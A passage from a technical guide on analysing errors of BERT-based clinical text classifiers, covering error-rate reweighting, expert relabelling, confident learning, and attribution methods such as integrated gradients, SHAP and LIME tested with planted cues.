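| Mass, metastases, infection | 457 | 46 | 10.1% | 37.0% | 37 |
| Stroke | 497 | 55 | 11.1% | 26.9% | 30 |
| Orbit, sinus, face | 426 | 60 | 14.1% | 4.9% | 7 |
| The other seven | 2,715 | 142 | 5.2% | 31.2% | 16 |
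| **All ten** | **4,095** | **303** | **7.4%** | **100%** | **90** |

The last column uses a separate error rate for each of the seven smaller protocols, not their pooled rate of 5.2%. The estimated natural error rate is 9.0%.

The priorities change more than the total does. Orbit, sinus and face orders cause the most errors in the test set, so an analyst who went by the raw counts would start there. In the hospital's natural mix of orders, they account for under 8% of errors. The mass and stroke protocols cause 33% of the errors in the test set but 74% in that mix. Like the test set, the estimate leaves out "routine brain" orders.

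Rare classes can make the adjustment much larger. Luschi, Nesi and Iadanza (2023), in *Evidence-based clinical engineering*, fine-tuned ClinicalBERT to find reports of medical device problems that involved information technology, such as software faults. Experts had marked 1,857 reports in a public US database as IT-related, and the team balanced these with 1,848 random reports from the rest. On 741 test reports, the model made four errors, all false positives, and its precision was 0.99.

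The database, however, has more than 260 unrelated reports for each IT-related one. The four false positives were about 1.1% of the unrelated test reports. If the model wrongly flagged the same share of the roughly 490,000 unrelated reports with text, it would raise about 5,300 false alarms alongside about 1,850 correct alerts, and precision would fall from 0.99 to 0.26. An estimate based on four errors is very rough, but precision would clearly be far lower than in the balanced test.

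### Which errors to read first, and how many

If there are too many errors to read, the ones that could harm patients should come first. In the Keio study, the best model was wrong by more than one priority level on 39 of 204 requests. It overestimated the urgency of 25 and underestimated the urgency of 14. Reviewers should start with the 14, since those patients could have waited too long for a scan.

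Errors with high scores are also worth reading early. If a model gives a score of 0.98 to a class other than the recorded one, either something in the text points strongly to that class or the recorded label is wrong. However, selecting errors by score may not shorten the list much, because Bergman and colleagues found that their BERT-based classifiers tended to give scores near 0 or 1 even when they were wrong.

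Another way to shorten the list is to train several models and look for the errors they share. Courtman, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining transformer-based classification of radiology reports*, fine-tuned RadBERT, a model pretrained on medical reports from US veterans' hospitals, to classify reports of head MRI scans. They trained five versions, each on a different four-fifths of the training data, and tested all five on the same 408 reports. One task was to decide whether a report described small vessel disease, which is damage to the brain's smallest blood vessels. At least one version was wrong on 44 reports, but all five were wrong on only seven. When the task was to recognise an abnormal scan, at least one version was wrong on 72 reports and all five were wrong on 13.

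The examples of shared errors in Courtman and colleagues' paper have plausible causes. In one, the models called an abnormal report normal, apparently because they applied a "No" in the first sentence to the second as well. In another, they gave too much weight to the phrase "vascular/ischaemic" and found small vessel disease where the radiologists had recorded none. But the five versions started from the same pretrained network, and any two shared three-quarters of their training reports, so their agreement doesn't show whether the errors come from a weakness of RadBERT or a difficulty that any model would have. Adding a model from a different family would help distinguish the two.

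Reading by priority finds serious problems quickly, but it gives a distorted picture of how common they are. To estimate percentages, the analyst also needs a random sample of errors. If a failure mode causes a share p of all errors, the chance of seeing it at least once in n random reads is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a failure mode that accounts for a share p of errors, a reviewer must read at least ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) randomly sampled errors. That is 59 errors for a failure mode that accounts for 5% of them, and 299 for one that accounts for 1%. When p is small, 3 ÷ p is a good approximation.

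However, seeing one example is rarely enough to recognise a pattern. To have a 95% chance of seeing three examples of a failure mode that makes up 5% of the errors, the analyst would have to read 124 errors. The formula also assumes a large set of errors. If BioBERT's 303 errors included three of one kind, the analyst would have to read 191 at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the three. With a set that small, it makes more sense to read every error.

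An analyst who wants to study failures in one class should sample errors within that class. A sample from all errors may include only one or two cases from a rare protocol, even if the model gets most orders for that protocol wrong. The analyst can then weight the results as in the table above to estimate how common each failure mode would be in practice.

### Reading the labels again

Some of the collected errors will be label errors. Luschi and colleagues read the four device reports that their model had flagged as IT-related but the experts had not, and concluded that the experts had mislabelled two of them. One described a mix-up of images after a communication error, and the other a system that froze while acquiring images. The remaining two were model errors, which the team attributed to the words "handpiece" and "numbers".

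The experts may have missed a large share of the IT-related reports. The two label errors came from about 370 randomly chosen "unrelated" reports, so roughly 0.5% of such reports may actually be IT-related. Across the database, that would be about 2,600 reports, more than the 1,857 that the experts had marked, and about half of the 5,300 expected false alarms could be correct classifications. With only two cases, the true number of missed reports could be anywhere from a few hundred to over nine thousand.

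The team judged these labels knowing what the model had predicted and which words had led to the prediction. That knowledge can sway a reader. In the Japanese CT study, a radiologist in training abandoned a correct choice after seeing the model's suggestion. It is more reliable to hide both the prediction and the recorded label, and to mix the errors with correctly classified cases so that readers cannot assume something is wrong with every case.

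Two experts should then label each text independently, choosing from the same classes as the model. They also need an option for texts that do not support a decision. Courtman and colleagues gave their radiologists the label "not enough information", which 157 of 2,038 reports received for abnormality and 160 for small vessel disease. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* similarly recommends that datasets keep uncertain findings as uncertain instead of forcing them into yes or no. Without such an option, both experts may make the same guess, which would make an unclear case look settled.

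Their answers can be sorted by a simple rule:

| The experts' answers | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Both choose the recorded label | Model error |
| Both choose the model's class | Label error |
| Both choose a third class | Label error and model error |
| They disagree, or accept more than one class | Label ambiguity |
| Both choose "unclear" | Label ambiguity, caused by insufficient text |

A third expert can settle disagreements when the team needs a single label for scoring, as one did at Courtman and colleagues' hospital. The record should still show that the first two experts disagreed, because the team should respond differently when a model picks one of two defensible classes than when it makes a plain mistake.

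The experts' agreement shows how far to trust these conclusions. The formula for Cohen's kappa is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two experts decide whether each of 200 orders needs the metastasis protocol, and agree on 170, or 85%. If each answers "yes" for 40% of the orders, they would agree on 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 52% by chance, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.52) ÷ 0.48 = 0.69. If each answers "yes" for only 10% and they still agree on 85%, chance agreement rises to 82% and kappa falls to 0.17. Teams should therefore report the raw agreement and the frequency of each class alongside kappa, and calculate kappa separately for the errors and the controls. Low agreement on the errors and high agreement on the controls would suggest that the model fails mainly on orders that experts also find difficult.

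That seems to be part of the explanation at Keio. A radiologist reread all 204 test requests, using only the text the models had received. Agreement with the original priorities, measured by a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties, was 0.221 for the radiologist and 0.254 for the best model. With only 204 requests, this difference is too small to show that the model was better. Both values are low, which Masayoshi and colleagues sensibly take as a sign that the priorities are hard to reproduce. The model and the radiologist also tended to err in the same direction, and neither greatly overestimated the urgency of a request that the other greatly underestimated.

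The original priorities may still have been reasonable. The radiologists who assigned them knew how many orders were pending, what equipment was free and whether a holiday was coming up, and sometimes the requesting physician had talked to them directly. None of this was in the text. As with the Swedish reports, someone should check the full record before treating a rejected label as a label error. If the label is right, further training on the same text is unlikely to help much.

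One of the Keio requests does look like a model error, because the model's priority was higher than both human readings. The request was for an ultrasound of the neck arteries before planned surgery on a patient whose aortic aneurysm had ruptured earlier. The original priority was 3 and the second reading was 2, but the model predicted 4.1, apparently because of words such as "ruptured" that usually signal an emergency.

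Repeated requests provide another, easier way to measure ambiguity. The Keio team merged near-identical requests before training and gave each group its most common priority. This made the training data more consistent, but it discarded the spread of priorities within each group, which would have shown how often radiologists gave different priorities to requests with almost the same wording. Where they did, no model could have matched all of those priorities from the text.

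### Screening labels automatically

Relabelling takes expert time, so a team with thousands of cases may want software to suggest which labels to check. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt and Jiang, 2019) introduces a method of the same name that estimates how often each true class receives each recorded label. The method needs scores for each case from a model that did not train on it. A team can get these through cross-validation, which involves repeatedly training on part of the data and scoring the rest.

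The software sets a threshold for each class by averaging the model's scores for that class over all the cases labelled with it. It flags a label as suspect if the case's score for a different class reaches that class's threshold. If the recorded class also reaches its threshold, the software flags the label only if another class that reached its threshold has a higher score.

Suppose orders labelled "stroke" have an average stroke score of 0.70, which is used as the threshold for that class. An order labelled "metastasis" with a stroke score of 0.75 would be flagged as a possible stroke order. Another "metastasis" order that scored 0.55 for stroke and 0.40 for metastasis would not be flagged, although the model misclassified it. Using a separate threshold for each class helps because a model may generally give lower scores to some classes than to others.

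*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes two ways in which noisy scores cause errors in the screen. The score for the true class can fall just short of its threshold, so the software misses the label error, or the score for another class can exceed its threshold by mistake. Calibration, which adjusts scores to match how often predictions are correct, can reduce the problem. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) tested this on 19 datasets of tables and text.

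A flagged example may also be one that people find easy to label. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021), a study of everyday photographs, found that human annotators showed no uncertainty about more than 30% of the images that confident learning had flagged. Some flags point to overlapping classes. When Northcutt and Jiang applied the method to a large image collection, they estimated that 645 pictures of missiles had the label "projectile", which is true but less specific. Imaging protocols can overlap in a similar way, and a hospital would have to clarify its definitions before anyone could correct the labels.

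A more serious weakness of confident learning for clinical data is that it assumes the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. The Swedish rule against downgrading breaks this assumption, because whether a mild reaction was labelled "serious" depended on what the reporter had ticked. If a hospital consistently gives one kind of case the wrong label, a model trained on its records will learn to do the same, and its scores will support the wrong label. Confident learning therefore works best for scattered label errors and may miss systematic ones.

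Language models can also audit labels by reading the cases. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes a check of MedCalc, a benchmark in which models calculate clinical scores from patient notes. Five copies of an AI auditor flagged 279 of 1,047 test labels, or 27%, as likely errors. A physician reviewed seven suspicious cases and agreed with the auditors on all of them. But a sample this small is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as about 65%, and the physician had chosen the cases and read the auditors' criticism before judging them. For some questions that could not be answered from the notes, the team proposed keeping the case and changing the correct answer to "not applicable", so that the benchmark would reward a model for declining to answer.

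### Why relabelling only the errors flatters the model

Suppose a model agrees with the recorded labels on 900 of 1,000 cases, an accuracy of 90%. Experts reread the 100 disagreements and judge the model correct on 60 of them. The team corrects those 60 labels and reports an accuracy of (900 + 60) ÷ 1,000 = 96%.

This treats all 900 agreements as correct, though nobody has checked them. If 5% of them are wrong, the model and the label are both wrong in 45 cases. Adding the 855 correct agreements to the 60 disagreements where the model was right gives a true accuracy of 915 ÷ 1,000, or 91.5%. Rereading only the disagreements can turn errors into correct predictions but never the reverse, so measured accuracy can only stay the same or rise. The device study has the same problem. Correcting its two label errors would raise the model's accuracy from 99.5% to 99.7%, but the team does not report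 rereading the other 737 reports.

The same problem arises when researchers evaluate medical tests by discrepant resolution, also called discrepancy analysis. They compare a new test with an imperfect older one and apply a third test only where the two disagree. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, notes that experts typically advise against the practice because it produces biased estimates. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* also gives its problems special attention.

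Investigating disagreements is still worthwhile, provided that the results do not replace the original score. In *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a test for microbes in joint fluid, the team ran further tests on samples with conflicting results and reported the findings, but did not use them to recalculate the panel's performance.

To correct the accuracy figure itself, experts also have to reread some of the reports on which the model and the recorded label agree. Bergman and colleagues' benchmark was suitably designed for this, because two assessors read 200 reserved reports without seeing the recorded labels, whether or not the models had classified them correctly. The assessors matched the recorded labels on 80% and 78% of reports, and the best model matched them on 78.5%. In several cases the models and both assessors agreed on an answer that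 differed from the label, which the team took as a likely sign of label errors.

In the example with 1,000 cases, the team could reread all 100 disagreements and a random 100 of the 900 agreements. If five of those agreements were wrong, the best estimate of the model's accuracy would be 91.5%. But five in 100 is compatible with a true rate of roughly 2% to 11%, which puts the accuracy between about 86% and 94%. The team would have to reread more of the agreements to find out whether the accuracy was above or below the original 90%.

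## Measuring which words drove a wrong prediction

Once experts have confirmed that the model, not the label, is wrong, the analyst can look for the words that led to the error. Several attribution methods score how much each word contributed to a prediction, but they can disagree about the same word in the same text. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a sentence in which the token "eastwood" gets the highest score under one method, the lowest under two others and a middling one under a fourth. Analysts therefore need to know what a method computes before they interpret its results.

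### Integrated gradients step by step

A gradient measures how fast the model's score changes when one of its input numbers changes slightly. The gradient at the real text can be close to zero even for an important word. For example, if an order mentions both "mets" and "metastases" and the metastasis score is already 0.99, a small change to the numbers representing either word barely changes the score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) solves this by starting from an uninformative baseline text and adding up the gradients along the way from there to the real text.

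The calculation has five steps:

1. Turn the real text and the baseline into lists of numbers of the same length, x and x′.
2. Create m evenly spaced inputs on the straight line from x′ to x.
3. Compute the gradient of the class score at each of these inputs, and average the gradients.
4. Multiply each average by the difference between the real number and the baseline number.
5. Add up the results for all the numbers that represent a token (768 in the standard BERT model).

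For input number i, steps 2 to 4 amount to

attribution of i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × sum over k = 1 to m of [gradient of F with respect to xᵢ, at x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)]

where F is the class score.

A two-word text is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose a model scores "no tumour" for the tumour protocol with the formula

F = 2t − 3nt

where t is 1 if "tumour" is present and 0 if it is absent, and n does the same for "no". "Tumour" alone adds 2 to the score, "no" alone adds nothing, and the combination subtracts 3. The score is therefore −1 for "no tumour" and 0 for an empty baseline.

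Along the straight line, t and n rise together from 0 to 1. The gradient is 2 − 3n for "tumour" and −3t for "no". Since n and t both average 0.5 along the line, the average gradients are 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and −1.5. Both t and n change by 1, so the attributions equal these averages, +0.5 for "tumour" and −1.5 for "no".

The two attributions add up to −1, the difference between the score of the text and the score of the baseline. This property, called completeness, holds for every text:

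sum of all attributions = F(x) − F(x′)

Completeness can be used to check whether there are enough steps. In the example, ten steps give +0.35 and −1.65, a sum of −1.30, which is off from the true difference by 30%. A hundred steps give a sum of −1.03. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5%, although a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend comparing the sum with the difference in scores and adding steps if they don't match. Passing this check shows only that the arithmetic is accurate. When Bastings and colleagues went from 100 to 1,000 steps, the method became hardly any better at finding the words that mattered.

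The method needs access to the network's gradients, so a hospital cannot use it on a model that it reaches only through a vendor's interface. The preprint by Talebi and colleagues incorrectly states that the model does not have to be differentiable. The proof of completeness assumes that the function is differentiable almost everywhere, as common neural networks are.

### Choosing the baseline input

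Attributions describe the difference between a text and its baseline, so changing the baseline can change them. Sundararajan and colleagues used a baseline of zeros for text. Although no real text consists of zeros, they argue that training tends to give unimportant words small numbers, so zero represents a word of no importance.

Another option is the padding token, which fills out short texts to a common length. Dürlich and colleagues rejected it because their models had never learned to attend to it. They used a sequence of mask tokens, which stand for hidden words during pretraining, for their BERT models and the token for unknown words for GPT-SW3. The mask token naturally represents a missing word, although it doesn't normally appear during BERT's fine-tuning.

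Real texts can also serve as baselines, as in the expected gradients method that Dürlich and colleagues used alongside integrated gradients. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows that completeness then means the attributions add up to the text's score minus the average score of the reference texts. The attributions therefore explain why a report looks more serious than the average reference report, rather than more serious than a text without words, as with a masked baseline. For a misclassified tumour order, an analyst could use correctly classified tumour orders as references to see which words made the model score it differently.

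Analysts should check the model's score for whichever baseline they choose. Suppose a blank order scores 0.60 for the stroke protocol, because stroke orders are so common in the training data, and a misclassified order scores 0.75. The attributions explain only the difference of 0.15, and no word in the order accounts for the other 0.60, which is the model's default. If many errors look like this, the mix of classes in the training data is a more likely cause than any cue in the text.

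Dürlich and colleagues raise a related problem with their own task. A report may count as non-serious only because it contains nothing serious, so it is unclear what a neutral text would be.

### From pieces of words to whole words

BERT splits rare words into pieces, and each piece gets its own attribution. Suppose it splits "meningioma" into three pieces with attributions of +0.5, +0.4 and −0.6. Dürlich and colleagues add the attributions, which gives the word +0.3. Talebi and colleagues use the attribution with the largest absolute value, which gives it −0.6. The word therefore counts in favour of the class under the first rule but against it under the second.

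Adding the scores of a word's pieces preserves completeness, so the word scores account for the whole change in the model's score. But large opposite values can cancel out and make an influential word look unimportant, and a long term can get a high total from many small scores. Taking the largest value avoids this cancellation but breaks completeness, and one extreme piece can determine the word's sign. It is safer to add the scores, and to look at the pieces individually when their scores are large and have opposite signs. The choice mostly affects medical terms such as "hippocampus", since common words like "rule" usually stay whole.

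### Leave-one-word-out, SHAP and LIME

The simplest alternative is to delete a word and run the model again:

attribution of a word = F(text) − F(text without the word)

Deleting one word at a time requires only the model's scores and one extra run per word. Its main weakness is that it can miss words that are redundant with each other. If an order contains both "seizure" and "epilepsy", and either is enough for the model to predict the seizure protocol, deleting just one doesn't change the score. Both words then get an attribution of zero, although together they determined the prediction.

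*Development and web deployment of an automated neuroradiology MRI protocoling tool* describes the opposite procedure, in which the team entered each word into the model on its own. This takes little computation and gives one score per word for the whole dataset. However, the scores don't account for context, so "tumour" has the same score whether or not "no" comes before it.

SHAP assigns each word a Shapley value, which is the average change in the model's score when that word is added, taken over every order in which the words could be added to an empty text. If "seizure" and "epilepsy" each produce the same change alone and adding the second has no further effect, whichever is added first gets all the credit, so each word's average is half. The Shapley values of all the words add up to the difference between the scores for the full text and the empty text. Because 50 words can be added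 in about 3 × 10⁶⁴ orders, software has to sample the orders or approximate the values another way. Some versions of SHAP need only the model's scores, while others use its gradients.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can differ even when both calculations are exact. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. With inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assigns the whole result to the input of 1, because only that input limits the result. Shapley values assign half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

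LIME creates many variants of a text by masking or deleting random words and runs the model on all of them. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the model's score from which words are present, giving more weight to variants closer to the original. Each word's coefficient is its attribution. LIME needs only the model's scores, but because the variants are random, two runs on the same text can give different results.

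| Method | Approximate cost for a 50-word order | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 gradient calculations | Gradients |
| Leave-one-word-out | 51 model runs | Scores |
| SHAP, sampling 100 orders of entry | 5,000 model runs | Scores |
| LIME | 1,000 model runs | Scores |

### Words that act together

The methods give different results for "no tumour", although none of them makes a mistake:

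| Method | "tumour" | "no" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | +0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |
| Shapley values | +0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |
| Leave-one-word-out | −1 | −3 | −4 |
| Each word alone | +2 | 0 | +2 |

According to integrated gradients, "tumour" supports the tumour protocol, yet deleting it raises the score from −1 to 0, because "no" has no effect alone. Deleting "no" instead raises the score from −1 to 2.

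The methods disagree because of the −3 that the two words produce together. Integrated gradients splits it equally, so "tumour" gets 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. Leave-one-word-out assigns the full −3 to each word, counting it twice. LIME falls between the two. Its coefficients are +0.5 and −1.5 if it weights all four variants equally, and they move towards −1 and −3 as it gives more weight to the variants closest to the original.

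An attribution for a single word therefore does not predict the effect of deleting or changing that word. This matters in clinical text, where phrases such as "no evidence of", "history of" and "rule out" change the meaning of what follows. Analysts should treat such a phrase as a unit, by adding up its attributions and deleting it as a whole. For "no tumour", the attributions add up to −1, and deleting both words raises the score by 1, so the two measures agree. In longer texts they may still differ, because the phrase can interact with the words around it.

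### Which class to explain

An analyst usually explains a correct prediction in terms of the class the model chose, but an error involves two classes, the one the model predicted and the one it should have predicted.

Suppose a classifier assigns the order for the man with lung cancer, new headaches and a fall to the head injury protocol. Its logits are 3.1 for head injury and 2.6 for metastasis, compared with 0.3 and 0.5 for the baseline. By completeness, the attributions must add up to 2.8 for head injury and 2.1 for metastasis. They might look like this:

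| Words | Head injury (predicted) | Metastasis (correct) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| fall | +2.1 | −0.4 | +2.5 |
| headaches | +0.9 | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| lung cancer | −0.2 | +1.2 | −1.4 |
| mets | −0.1 | +0.5 | −0.6 |
| All other words | +0.1 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| **Total** | **+2.8** | **+2.1** | **+0.7** |

"Headaches" supports both protocols almost equally, so it had little effect on the choice between them, even though an explanation of the predicted class alone would rank it as the second most important word. The last column shows that "fall" outweighed "lung cancer" and "mets" combined. In the metastasis column, "mets" contributes less than "headaches", so the model may not have learned the abbreviation properly.

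It is usually best to explain the difference between the two logits, because the prediction depends only on such differences. Adding 5 to every logit would leave all the softmax scores unchanged, so part of a word's contribution to a single logit may have no effect on the prediction. With integrated gradients, a word's attribution for the difference is its attribution for one logit minus its attribution for the other. If a vendor's interface returns only softmax scores, the analyst can use the logarithm of the ratio of the two scores, which equals the difference between the logits.

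With a yes-or-no classifier, it makes little difference which class the analyst explains, because a word that counts towards one class counts equally against the other. Dürlich and colleagues therefore explained the "serious" class for every report. When such a model wrongly classifies a report as non-serious, the words with large negative attributions are possible causes. The correct class should come from the experts' second reading of the labels. Otherwise the analyst may try to explain an error when the prediction was right and the original label was wrong.

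### Checking whether the attributions are right

Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out that when an attribution looks strange, it is hard to tell whether the model or the attribution method is at fault. So they built their method from mathematical requirements, but meeting those requirements doesn't guarantee that the method will find the important words in a real classifier.

Analysts often check attributions with an erasure test, which deletes the highest-ranked words. But Talebi and colleagues measured the drop in F1 on the whole test set, and BERT had classified most of those orders correctly, so the result shows little about the attributions for errors. An analyst should run the test separately on the misclassified orders and measure the score of the wrong class. Deleting the word that drove an error should lower that score and might even correct the prediction.

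A test can also be circular if it measures the same thing as the method it evaluates. Leave-one-word-out ranks words by how much the model's score changes when each one is removed, so it will do well in any test that deletes one word and measures the change.

A more basic problem is that the edited text doesn't resemble real text. A model may respond oddly to sentences with missing words because it wasn't trained on any. Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, demonstrated this with a model that predicts whether a patient will have a long hospital stay. They wrote a short note about a fictional patient with chest pain and used LIME to produce 500 variants with random words masked. The model gave 86 of them, or 17%, a score above 0.75 for a long stay, including one that began "Patient a 65-year-old with type diabetes".

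LIME and SHAP calculate their attributions from scores for such broken texts, so the problem affects them as well as the test. But the demonstration by Miok and colleagues gives limited evidence, because they do not report the score of the intact note, so it is unclear whether masking made the model overconfident. They had also trained the model only on patients with kidney stones, so a note about chest pain was unlike its training data before any masking. Replacing words with a neutral token may do less damage than deleting them. In tests by Bastings and colleagues, LIME was on average more accurate when it masked words than when it deleted them.

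Analysts can also check whether attributions agree between two methods, across several runs of LIME, or across copies of the model trained with different random seeds. Dürlich and colleagues made the last comparison with KB-BERT. Agreement does not prove that attributions are right, since two methods can share a flaw, and methods can also disagree without either being wrong, as the "no tumour" example shows.

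Dürlich and colleagues also compared each model with a version that had the same pretraining but had not been trained on reports labelled for seriousness. If both versions had produced similar attributions, the attributions would have reflected the wording of the reports and not what the model had learned about seriousness. With integrated gradients, the two versions' rankings of all words were nearly unrelated, with a Kendall's tau between −0.10 and 0.04.

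The average attributions show much the same pattern. In the trained KB-BERT, words on the agency's list of warning terms averaged 0.035 and other words 0.001. In the untrained version, both groups averaged slightly below zero. But in an untrained AER-BERT, the warning terms already had slightly higher attributions than other words. A method that fails this test is useless for error analysis, but one that passes may still rank the words incorrectly, because the test only shows that the attributions depend on training.

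### Planted cues in text

The most direct check is to plant a cue whose influence is known and see whether the method finds it. Bastings and colleagues took three sets of English texts (two of film reviews and one of Wikipedia comments), added invented tokens to copies of some of the texts, and labelled those copies according to the tokens. The added examples made each dataset 20% larger. In the simplest version, one token determined the label. In the others, the token counted only if a second one was also present, or the order of two tokens determined the label.

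The team then confirmed that the models relied on the planted tokens. On test texts that all contained the cue, BERT models trained with it were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained without it were right only half the time. The planted tokens were therefore the most important words in those texts, and a good attribution method should have ranked them first. Bastings and colleagues measured precision as the share of the top k tokens that were planted, where k is the number of tokens in the cue.

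| Method, applied to BERT | Average precision over nine tests | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.98 | 0.87–1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 variants | 0.83 | 0.59–1.00 |
| LIME, 100 variants | 0.68 | 0.44–0.91 |
| Integrated gradients of the logit, mask baseline | 0.65 | 0.47–0.99 |
| Integrated gradients of the logit, zero baseline | 0.44 | 0.29–0.59 |
| Integrated gradients of the probability, mask baseline, 100 steps | 0.43 | 0.27–0.80 |
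| Integrated gradients of the logit, padding baseline | 0.36 | 0.14–0.79 |

The LIME results in the table come from variants that replaced masked words with the unknown-word token. Increasing the number of variants from 100 to 1,000 brought most of the improvement, and a further increase to 3,000 added little.

Integrated gradients performed poorly, and its accuracy depended heavily on the settings. Talebi and colleagues describe their baseline only as "blank". If they meant padding, they made their word lists using the least accurate baseline in these tests. The mask baseline that Dürlich and colleagues chose did better, but even with logits it missed about a third of the planted tokens on average.

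The best method for BERT was also one of the simplest. It takes the gradient at the real text and computes its size for each token as the square root of the sum of the squared values. The result is never negative, so it can show that "fall" mattered but not which class it made more likely. An analyst could use this method to find influential words, then delete each one to find the direction of its effect.

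The methods ranked differently on an LSTM, an older type of network. The size of the gradient had a precision of only about 0.5 in six of the nine LSTM tests, and integrated gradients did better. Each result also comes from a single training run, and the invented tokens completely determined the label. A real cue such as "rule out" is less closely tied to the label and appears among clinical words that also affect the prediction, so it may be harder to find.

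A hospital can run the same test on its own data. It would add an invented token to copies of some training orders, assign all the copies to one protocol, train a copy of its classifier and check whether the attributions rank the token first. The test takes one extra training run and shows which method and settings work for that type of model and text.

### Cues that nobody suspects

Finding a cue is harder when the analyst does not know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They planted three kinds of cue: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. To test whether a model relied on a cue, they added it to images the model had assigned to other classes. A model counted as reliant if it then assigned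 more than 85% of those images to the cue's class, and as sound if it assigned fewer than 10% to that class.

Attributions highlighted the cue when it was known and visible, but they worked less well for the blur. They also raised false alarms by highlighting cues in sound models, which did not depend on them. On images without the cue, attributions for models that relied on it looked too much like those for sound models to expose the problem.

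The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use. Participants who had not been told about possible cues could not detect the model's reliance on them with any of the three kinds of explanation tested. Only one kind helped those who had been told, and only when the cues were visible. That kind measures the influence of concepts the user defines in advance, so it would not have helped with an unknown cue.

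*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a response from the same year, proposes a way to compare all types of explanation when the cue is unknown, and concludes more optimistically that some of them may be effective. This does not establish whether a person would notice the cue. Attributions do sometimes reveal cues that nobody was looking for. For example, Sundararajan and colleagues found that a model for classifying questions treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

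Adebayo and colleagues used images, but the same difficulties probably arise with text. A form heading is like the hospital tag, because it appears in one place and a reader can recognize it. The length of a note or the style of its author is more like the blur, because it is spread over the whole text. The chatty style of consumers in the Swedish reports may be a cue of this kind. A model may therefore use spurious cues even when attributions highlight nothing suspicious.

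Adebayo and colleagues also advise choosing inputs that contain a suspected cue and explaining the model's output for the class associated with it, to confirm that the model relies on the cue. For example, to check whether "fall" favours the head injury protocol, an analyst would compute attributions for that protocol on orders that mention a fall, including those the model classified correctly.

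### Function words and form text in clinical notes

More recent work on clinical text shows how hard attributions can be to read. Miok and colleagues trained their model on 467 discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones from MIMIC-IV and applied LIME to 20 summaries. The words that appeared most often in the summaries' top tens included "no", "and" and "Your", along with numbers and underscores. After the team filtered out such tokens, terms such as "pain", "blood" and "cystoscopy" (a bladder examination) ranked highest.

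Miok and colleagues regard the filtered-out words as uninformative and conclude that LIME overemphasizes them. They may be right, but the model may also have relied on these words. "No" reverses the meaning of the words after it, and "Your" may come from the instructions to patients at the end of a summary. The length of those instructions could be related to the length of the stay. If the model did rely on these words, filtering them out would hide the shortcut that an analyst is looking for.

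In the deletion test, removing the one or two highest-ranked words sharply lowered the model's score for its prediction, but the effect levelled off after three or four. Many of the function words may therefore have been low on the lists, where attributions mean little. Analysts should read only the first few words of a list and delete any odd ones to see whether the score changes.

Masayoshi and colleagues had similar trouble when they used SHAP on ultrasound requests. The same word could have very different values in different requests, and text that appeared in every request, such as field names, could be assigned importance that belonged to other text. They adjusted the calculation to reduce the influence of shared text, but in the request about the ruptured aneurysm, the highlighted text still included part of the Japanese word for "scrotum", which appeared only in the name of an examination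 category.

Some variation in a word's attribution between texts is legitimate. For example, "ruptured" should count for more in an emergency than in a request before planned surgery. But variation makes average attributions, like those in the word lists from Stanford, less informative, because a word that strongly favours a class in some orders and opposes it in others can have an average attribution near zero.

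### Choosing a method

The best choice depends on what the analyst wants to find out and on the access that the model allows.

| Purpose | Suitable method | What to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Screen many errors, with access to gradients | Integrated gradients with a mask baseline and sub-words added up | Difference between the logits of the predicted and correct classes |
| Locate the most influential words in a BERT model | Size of the gradient | Predicted class |
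| Find clinical words that the model undervalues | Integrated gradients | Correct class |
| Study short orders without access to gradients | Leave-one-word-out, including whole phrases | Difference between the two classes |
| Study longer notes without access to gradients | LIME with at least 1,000 variants, repeated to check stability | Difference between the two classes |
| Follow up a suspected cue | Attributions for errors and correct predictions that contain it | The class that the cue goes with |

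Integrated gradients is a reasonable default for screening, despite its poor results with planted cues, because it shows whether each word raised or lowered a class's score. It also lets the analyst detect calculation errors, since the word attributions should add up to the difference between the model's scores for the input and the baseline. It should not be the only method. For errors that could seriously harm a patient, the analyst should also delete the highest-ranked words and phrases and check whether the wrong class's score falls.

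Published error analyses would be easier to compare if teams reported all their settings, including the baseline, the class, the number of steps, the rule for sub-words, and whether they explained a logit or a probability. In tests by Bastings and colleagues, changing only the baseline from mask tokens to padding lowered the average precision of integrated gradients from 0.65 to 0.36.

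## Finding patterns shared by many errors

Attributions explain one prediction at a time, so an analyst who has explained 300 errors has 300 lists of words. Almost any list will contain something odd, so a word deserves suspicion only when its attributions in the errors differ from those in comparable texts that the model classified correctly.

### Comparing errors with correct predictions

With a yes-or-no classifier, the analyst compares false negatives with true positives, and false positives with true negatives. The texts in each comparison have the same label, so a difference between them can't simply reflect the difference between the classes. For false negatives, the calculation for each word is

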